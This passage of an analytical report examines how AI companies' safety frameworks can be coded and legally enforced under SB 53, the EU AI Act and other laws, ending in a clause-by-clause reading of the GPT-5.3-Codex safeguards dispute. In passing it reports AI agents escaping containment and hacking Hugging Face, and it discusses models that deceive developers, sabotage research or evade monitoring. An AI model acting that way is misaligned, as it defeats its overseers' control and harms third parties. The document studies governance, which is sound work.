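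Coggins and colleagues apply this argument inconsistently. They code the filibuster sentence as a refusal, which is as strong as a demand, even though a document cannot physically stop the advisers from obstructing a decision. The code makes sense only as a judgement about what the text rules out, and by that standard some other sentences would be demands. For example, OpenAI writes that systems with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The study's tables of coded clauses omit both this sentence and the instruction to halt development, which are the framework's firmest wording.

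A coder who never uses the code "demand" can still separate sentences that permit an action from sentences that call for one, but can't show how firmly a sentence calls for it. Coggins and colleagues give the code "request" to an aim (the advisers "will strive to" make non-disruptive recommendations), a power (Leadership appoints the advisers) and a responsibility (Leadership resources the work). Coded the same way, a much stricter policy would get "request" for even its strictest clauses.

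Coders could avoid this by judging the text separately from its enforcement. They would code a clause as a "demand" if the text leaves the named actor no choice, and note separately whether any outsider could enforce it. The table recodes four clauses this way.

| Clause | Published code | Code from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can decide without the advisers | Leadership: allow; advisers: refuse | The same |
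| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee: request | Board: allow; Leadership: refuse |
| OpenAI drops the "medium" risk level | Leadership: encourage | Leadership: allow |
| A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release | None in the tables | Leadership: demand, but Leadership also judges what is sufficient |

There is a case for coding the board's power as a request. The sentence granting it begins "Where necessary" and follows a mention of the board's oversight role, so OpenAI seems to expect the board to act if something goes wrong. But Coggins and colleagues code Leadership's power to reject recommendations as "allow", and the board's "may" is no stronger than Leadership's "can". They also code the filibuster sentence from both sides, but they leave out Leadership's side of the board's sentence. That side is a refusal, because the chief executive cannot insist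 on a decision that the board has reversed. As a result, the chief executive looks less constrained in the published coding than in the text.

The board may find this power hard to use in practice. Coggins and colleagues point to 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to hold the chief executive to account and failed. This is good evidence about institutional legitimacy, one of the model's conditions, but their tables have no column for the conditions. A coder who added one could record that the board formally has the power and that its last public attempt to use its authority failed.

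"Encourage" is too strong a code for dropping the Medium level. OpenAI explained that the "low" and "medium" levels were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) had already permitted the release of models that it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. The company released its o1 model with Medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. Dropping the level did not change that permission. The main loss was that outsiders would no longer learn when a model had moved from low to medium. The study offers no evidence that a Medium rating had ever delayed a release, although a coder could argue that not having to announce one makes a release easier.

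The last row of the table best supports the study's overall conclusion. OpenAI sets no fixed standard for "sufficiently", and Leadership has the final say on whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive therefore has to meet a condition and also decides whether the company has met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Readers can also disagree about when a condition applies, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

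Coggins and colleagues describe their method as replicable, but they explain the codes only briefly and report no test in which two people coded the clauses independently. A short rulebook would help, for instance by having coders label "may" and "can" as "allow" unless another sentence makes the action a duty, and code every clause for each actor it affects.

### After the law changed

The remark about the PDF file was more accurate in September 2025, when the study came out, than it is now. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so an outsider can now penalise a company for breaching its published framework.

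For OpenAI, however, the law's requirement applies to the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under the Californian law, and not to the Preparedness Framework. The newer document's highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI attaches no instruction to halt development. Instead, it writes that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk sufficiently. When OpenAI announced the newer document, it described the Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", and the halt may be one of them.

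In other respects the newer document is broader. It covers harmful manipulation, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths. An analyst who repeated the MIT comparison with both documents would probably count more than three categories. OpenAI refers readers who want more detail on its deployment decisions to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which contains the filibuster sentence. Affordance analysis cannot determine whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

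As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision of its Preparedness Framework that it announced on 18 August. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an update to the Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should behave, but no new framework. Most of the existing framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework.

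When discussing Critical models in version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It then reached that level while version 2 was still in place. A coder who had labelled the sentence a commitment would now record a breach, but the word "expect" makes it only a forecast.

### Reading for rhetoric

Affordance analysis works best on clauses that give someone a power or a task. It is less useful for the mission statements, blog posts and opinion pieces in which companies explain what they mean by safety. Researchers who use critical discourse analysis study how such language makes certain arrangements look natural or legitimate, and who gains authority as a result. They also look for what a text leaves out.

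De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, applied this approach to 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose the companies based on chatbot market share. They then searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), collected the top 25 results for each company and screened them for relevance. They excluded duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. Of the 75 documents, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and nine were help pages or research documents. Collection ended in July 2025.

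The sample fairly represents what a member of the public might find by searching, but it is less suitable for studying policy. A search engine's ranking determined which documents were included, and their ages and purposes vary widely. For example, the sample includes both OpenAI's 2018 Charter and a post from when GPT-4 was the company's latest model. The results therefore can't show how a company's position changed from one version of a policy to the next.

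De and colleagues coded the documents in three stages. They first coded the content, with codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". One researcher drafted these codes from a random subset of the documents and refined them with a second researcher. Both then independently coded five more documents from each company and revised the codes. They repeated this process twice before the first researcher coded the whole collection. Next they coded the language, with labels such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors". Finally, they compared the two sets of codes to identify the assumptions behind the documents. They published their codebook and documents, so others can check their interpretations, but they give no figure for how often the two coders agreed.

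De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies wrote much more about responsibility than about accountability. Responsibility here means looking after safety in future, while accountability means having to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies spread responsibility widely. Anthropic wrote that it could not do the work alone and invited researchers, policy experts and industry partners to help. Google asked governments and civil society for specific guidance, placed companies and developers on the "frontline of defense", and warned users not to trust AI systems too much. The companies wrote much less about who would face consequences if a model caused harm. Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability rules, since the wrong ones might "place unfair blame" or stifle innovation.

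In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, many of these passages have several possible actors and no "or else". When a company writes that safety is a "collective effort", the auditor can ask which person or team is responsible for a task and what happens if they do not do it. Often the passage contains no answer, and the auditor should count it as a statement rather than a commitment.

De and colleagues also found that companies presented safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology. This is probably true, and it's a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release. De and colleagues point out that it also gives companies room to fail, because a harm nobody could have predicted is hard to call a broken promise.

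Some of their interpretations are hard to test. Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as a way to strengthen Google's authority, because treating these uses as exceptions makes the company the natural authority over everything else. The interpretation is plausible, since Google also wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in "the vast majority of instances". But if asking for outside control and resisting it both count as ways of gaining authority, it is hard to see what Google could have written that would count against the thesis. The study also has no comparison group. Documents from drug companies or airlines might be just as vague about accountability, in which case we would learn little from the pattern about AI companies in particular.

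This kind of analysis also cannot establish what is binding. The codes describe themes and ways of persuading, and the same theme can appear in a legal duty or a slogan. Companies may still be accountable even if the documents don't mention it, because a company has no reason to list in a blog post the contracts, negligence rules and statutes under which it might have to pay for harm.

The findings can still help an auditor decide which clauses to check. Anthropic, for example, compared the testing of AI models to the monitoring and inspection of nuclear power stations. Nuclear regulators can close a plant, so an auditor who reads this comparison should check whether anyone outside the company has similar power over a model. De and colleagues also found that companies expressed support for independent evaluation, but version 2 of OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI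 promises to have outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities if "we deem" that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

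## Which safety statements the law can enforce

Coding a clause shows how much freedom it leaves the people it names. Whether anyone outside the company can hold them to it depends on the law, and the same sentence can be binding in one document and not in another. A legal reader therefore asks who can enforce a statement, what conduct they can enforce it against, what the penalty is, and what defenses the company has. The table lists the answers for four laws or bodies of law.

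| Law | Who can enforce it | Against what conduct | Penalty | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Breaking the company's own framework, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, missing reports | Up to $1 million per violation | For statements only: good faith and reasonableness |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, or to report serious incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company followed the Code of Practice, or did enough by other means |
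| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, customers | Deceiving customers | Often an order first, with fines for breaking it; some states can fine at once | The claim would not mislead a reasonable customer, or did not affect the purchase |
| US Securities Act | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Untrue or misleading statements in a share offering | Investors' losses | The investor knew the truth, or the loss had another cause |

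### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework on ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

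The law requires the framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each listed topic, but it sets no threshold that a company must adopt and no safeguard that it must build. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly (2025), developers need only set out "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never used outside assessors could comply by stating that in its framework.

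SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring companies to "comply with" their own safety frameworks. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that skips a test it promised in its framework, but not from one that wrote only that it "may" run the test. Each definite promise therefore adds to a company's legal exposure, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may".

A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. The rule could apply to statements made outside the framework, such as in a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who honestly but wrongly announces that a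 model passed its tests has acted in good faith, but a court might still find the statement unreasonable if the executive hadn't looked at the results. A company that breaks its framework by honest mistake has no equivalent defence, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The rule on statements can apply even to voluntary documents. Anthropic's roadmap goal for finding jailbreaks was not binding, and missing it would have brought no penalty under SB 53. But Anthropic then reported that it had met the goal, based on a comparison of its automated system with bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Nothing suggests that the report was false. If it had been, and Anthropic had lacked reasonable grounds for it, the Attorney General could probably have treated it as a misleading statement about managing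 catastrophic risk.

The penalty clause names only large developers, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers. This part of the law sets no penalty for smaller developers who break the ban, so for them it is what Crawford and Ostrom call a norm, a requirement without an "or else".

A company can also change its framework at any time without approval, even to drop a promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but gives no official the power to reject the justification. The law is also unclear about which version governs the company's conduct between the change and its publication.

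The maximum penalty is small compared with these companies' revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The cap would matter more if a court counted every model, or every day, as a separate violation.

The Attorney General also has to find out about a breach before suing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it.

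Whistleblowers have mixed protection under California's AI law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would probably fall outside that group. However, the law expressly preserves California's general whistleblower statute for other employees who report violations, so "illusion" is too strong a word.

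California's SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it defines such incidents narrowly. They include death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his broader original bill.

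### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety plans, report catastrophic incidents and accept oversight from the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the terms Hochul announced in December 2025, the state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same terms set a start date of 1 January 2027, so an auditor working before then should list the New York duties as pending.

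Illinois's SB 315 tries to fill the gap in verification. It follows the other two laws on transparency but also requires third-party audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The auditor has to review whether a developer is complying with its own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one, possibly because companies would be audited against policies they wrote themselves.

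In the European Union, the AI Act itself obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they have met those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the code's safety chapter shows roughly what a signatory has to write. It has sections on risk tiers, on safety and security measures and how well they work, on when the company expects to reach higher tiers, and on how it decides that a risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to similar topics, but not to justify accepting a risk.

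A company that breaks a promise under the code has not automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company failed in a duty under the Act, and the broken promise would be evidence. A company that never signed the code must still meet the Act's requirements by some other adequate means. An auditor who checked only the list of signatories would therefore misjudge the legal obligations of both companies.

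Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. The Act also allows much larger fines than SB 53. If a company matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue for four quarters, a fine of 3 percent of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

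However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on how a single definition is read. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. A large penalty is of limited use if the company and the regulator can't agree on which incidents must be reported.

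### Customers and investors

Under general consumer-protection law, the FTC can act against a business whose claims would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, without having to prove that the business meant to deceive them. A factual claim such as "We test every model for this danger before release" could mislead customers in this sense, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to do so. A coder's specificity label for a sentence is therefore a rough guide to whether consumer law could apply to it.

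Privacy policies offer a precedent for enforcing safety statements. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its published promises about users' data. The settlement put Facebook under a supervisory order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The fine came seven years after the settlement, which is a long time for a policy about frontier models.

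In 2026 the FTC made formal demands of AI companies, and in June Florida sued OpenAI. Neither step establishes that a company deceived anyone. States can penalise companies sooner than the federal government can, since Florida's consumer statute allows fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without an earlier order. But a consumer-protection case requires evidence that a customer was deceived, and a promise about how a company will handle models it uses only internally may have no obvious effect on what anyone buys.

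Investors have stronger rights over a narrower set of documents. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement. Once it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue over untrue or misleading statements in it without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was a preliminary version. On its cover, Anthropic says that an independent trust will generally have the authority to choose a majority of the board, and that a company organised by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Both facts about control can be checked. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which readers could not learn from a safety framework.

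The filing is a worse place to look for promises. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning doesn't commit the company to anything, and it protects the company because investors who have read about a danger will find it harder to complain of being misled. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic still plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Playing down both makes sense in a document whose readers can sue if they lose money.

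These investors can also recover only money. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its share price went up, they would have no loss to claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets stockholders sue to enforce that balance, but not the people affected. In a listed company, stockholders must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

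### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI has a set of duties that no other AI company has. A nonprofit used to control its business, so the company had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, before it could turn that business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, has compared these concessions with what OpenAI has done since.

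On safety and security matters, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these matters and can require safeguards, up to halting a release. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework, but cannot use them to remove the committee's power under the agreements. OpenAI has not updated the framework to mention this power, so a coder who reads only the framework will underestimate the board's power.

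The agreements also require OpenAI to adopt its 2018 Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. For years this was a statement of intent. Under the agreements, officials could now ask OpenAI about the promise, though OpenAI would still have to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough.

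There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. The testimony does not establish which models were involved or what worried the committee.

Not For Private Gain gives several reasons to doubt that this oversight is strong enough. The committee consists of part-time board members, with no sign of dedicated staff. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, although the agreements required a second independent member within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contractual language that defines "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which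 decisions need the committee's approval.

That last gap matters most for an auditor. The attorneys general can enforce the agreements, but members of the public generally can't. The public has seen only some of the terms, so it has to rely on these two state officials to notice a breach. The agreements do require OpenAI to publish an annual report on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain asks that the first report explain when the committee used its authority and how OpenAI informed the committee of safety incidents.

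### Why the choice of document matters

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, so a company with two safety documents will want to choose which one counts as the framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it wrote that developers would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. A reader could reasonably have expected that policy to become the legally binding document.

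On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a separate plan for complying with SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic also uses it to help meet the requirements in New York and the EU.

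The two documents differed sharply on what happens when a model becomes dangerous. The comparison below uses the scaling policy in force when Anthropic published the compliance framework. It follows *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 |
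|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A model reaches a stated capability | A model falls into a risk tier |
| What Anthropic must do | Put the matching safeguard in place, or pause | Nothing fixed: the tiers carry no binding safeguards |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody, under Anthropic's reading | California's Attorney General |

Gallagher concludes that the detailed promises are not legally binding, while the binding document is "vague and discretionary". The criticism is persuasive on this provision, because the promise to pause, which would have been the hardest for Anthropic to keep, was in the voluntary policy, which the state could not enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise from that policy as well.

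The criticism shouldn't extend to the whole compliance framework. Anthropic says the framework sets out a system for evaluating models against each category of risk and covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. If Anthropic failed to carry out a procedure it had promised in the framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, regardless of what the framework leaves unspecified about safeguards.

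Anthropic's reason for the division is that the two documents have different purposes. It describes the compliance framework as its response to regulation, and the scaling policy as a voluntary account of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Version 3.1 of the policy likewise leaves legal requirements that differ from it to "separate documents". This reasoning has some merit, because a company that risked a fine for every ambitious sentence would write fewer of them, and outsiders would learn less about what it thought necessary. Anthropic also wrote in the same post that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", but that is true only of commitments that a company puts in its legal framework.

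OpenAI has made the same division, with its Frontier Governance Framework as the legal document. The coalition Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation of models, while in the newer document OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older promise is also conditional, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The coalition's more serious point is about scope. It reads the Preparedness Framework as covering models that OpenAI uses internally and the newer framework as applying largely to models it releases. SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use, so one with little about them might not comply with the law.

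It is also uncertain whether a company can settle the matter by labelling its documents. The California Legislature defined a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A detailed voluntary policy fits that description quite well, and the legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally. An attorney general could therefore argue that such a policy is part of the company's framework, whatever the company calls it. The company would answer that the law requires "a" framework, and that it has published a document under that name. Until a court decides, an auditor should record a voluntary policy as probably unenforceable and note the argument that it can be enforced.

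### Whether a duty is worth having

A legal reading can show that a provision is binding without showing that it does any good. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework was designed to be easy to pass.

Stricter duties also have a drawback. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop while its rivals continue, everyone who runs or interprets the tests has a reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but attaching a fine to the same threshold would increase the pressure on testing, which is the part of the process outsiders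 find hardest to check.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts part of this reasoning. GovAI, a research organisation, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A personal post on the same revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that readers too easily got the impression that the company had bound itself. The policy's text did allow revision. That is a good argument for having someone outside the company enforce such commitments, since a promise that its author can withdraw gives little assurance in the situation for which it was made.

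The remaining disagreement is about who should write the standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing specific practices, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. The American Enterprise Institute similarly calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point". Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies don't write the rules for their own audits. Frontier AI has no such body, so enforcing a framework still mostly means holding a company to whatever it was willing to write.

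A company may also keep its word when the law doesn't require it to. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal early, although it faced no penalty for missing it. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work as Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity, although the instruction to halt is in its Preparedness Framework and not in the document it wrote for SB 53. The pause covered only part of the work, but someone who considered only enforceability would have predicted no pause at all. Finding this kind of evidence requires tracking what companies do, because a legal analysis can't show it.

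### Enforcement in late 2026

By early December 2026, California did not appear to have announced a penalty against any company under SB 53, although critics had alleged at least one breach, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The lack of a penalty could mean that companies are complying, that their frameworks contain little to breach, or that the Attorney General lacks the evidence or the inclination to sue. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on whistleblower complaints, and the Office of Emergency Services on safety incidents. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how many warnings the state received but not which company broke which promise.

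In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an early stage of an experiment and a way to produce evidence about AI risks. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check the companies' claims. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report calls on the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. Because the law lets companies choose their own promises, deciding how much detail a framework needs could affect enforcement more than raising the fine would.

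The report discloses that three people who contributed to it have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer. One member of its writing group now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, while Ball, who was on its advisory group, is at OpenAI. These moves also illustrate how few people have the expertise to check a frontier company and how many employers want to hire them.

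SB 53 may not last in its present form. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks in their place. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* still describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. California may go further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alone can enforce SB 53, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow the development of AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

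## Close reading of disputed clauses

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a dispute about compliance may depend on what a single clause means. Lawyers approach such disputes by close reading, interpreting the clause word by word along with its definitions, its exceptions and any passages it refers to. Policy analysts use the method too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), for example, goes provision by provision through OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal regulation.

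The reader takes six steps:

1. Find the operative verb, which shows whether the company must act, may act or only hopes to.
2. Find the trigger, meaning the facts that bring the clause into play.
3. Look up the defined terms, including any appendix the clause refers to.
4. Look for exceptions, which may be in another section.
5. Identify who decides whether the facts fit the trigger.
6. Find out who can amend the clause.

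### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several measures, including an instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards should stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research, while OpenAI's staff are using it.

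The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, on its reading, a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to trigger. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It published this interpretation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, where it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

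The verb "require" is firm and not in dispute. Although it appears in a column of "guidelines", OpenAI did not defend itself by calling the measure optional.

The trigger is harder to interpret. The instruction has two explicit conditions, a High rating and large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High and announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI did not argue that its internal use was too small to count. Long-range autonomy does not appear in the instruction. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI warns there that a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk if it also had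 long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument is based on the purpose of the safeguards. The framework calls them "risk-specific", and the only danger in that row that misalignment safeguards clearly address is the danger from a model escaping control. If that danger arises only when a model has long-range autonomy, the safeguards would do little for a model without it.

The definitions favour the Midas Project's reading. Appendix C.2 lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Under the appendix, a lack of autonomy is therefore a way of meeting the requirement, whereas OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement didn't apply. On OpenAI's reading, the appendix would never apply to a model without long-range autonomy, so that claim would have almost no use.

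In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI writes that it should "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. Read literally, this applies to every model with a High rating. But the passage appears under the heading "Potential response", in a row about long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability. An auditor could test this against past practice by checking whether OpenAI produced a report for each of the several models it had already treated as High in biology, as the literal reading would have required.

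The two readings assign the burden of proof differently. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or rely on some other safeguard. If OpenAI is right, it had no such duty unless the model had long-range autonomy. The difference matters because OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on proxies. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been enough for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

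The overlap between OpenAI's definitions also weakens its position. A model can qualify for a High rating by automating attacks from end to end, and long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out end-to-end automation by GPT-5.3-Codex, and it applied the High rating as a precaution, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy. It is hard to see how a model could automate a whole attack while lacking the autonomy to carry one out.

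The test results do not settle the matter. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the new model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.

OpenAI did not invoke the framework's exception for rivals' releases in its defence. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive makes the final decision. The group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but OpenAI names nobody to settle what a disputed safeguard clause means. The company could have clarified the clause before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. A note in a system card explains what OpenAI meant but does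 not amend the framework.

On balance, the text supports the Midas Project's view of the trigger. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. This does not prove a breach. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including the advisory group, had found no long-range autonomy. If the company documented those findings well enough, it may have met the requirement, even though it said the requirement did not apply.

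### After the Hugging Face hack

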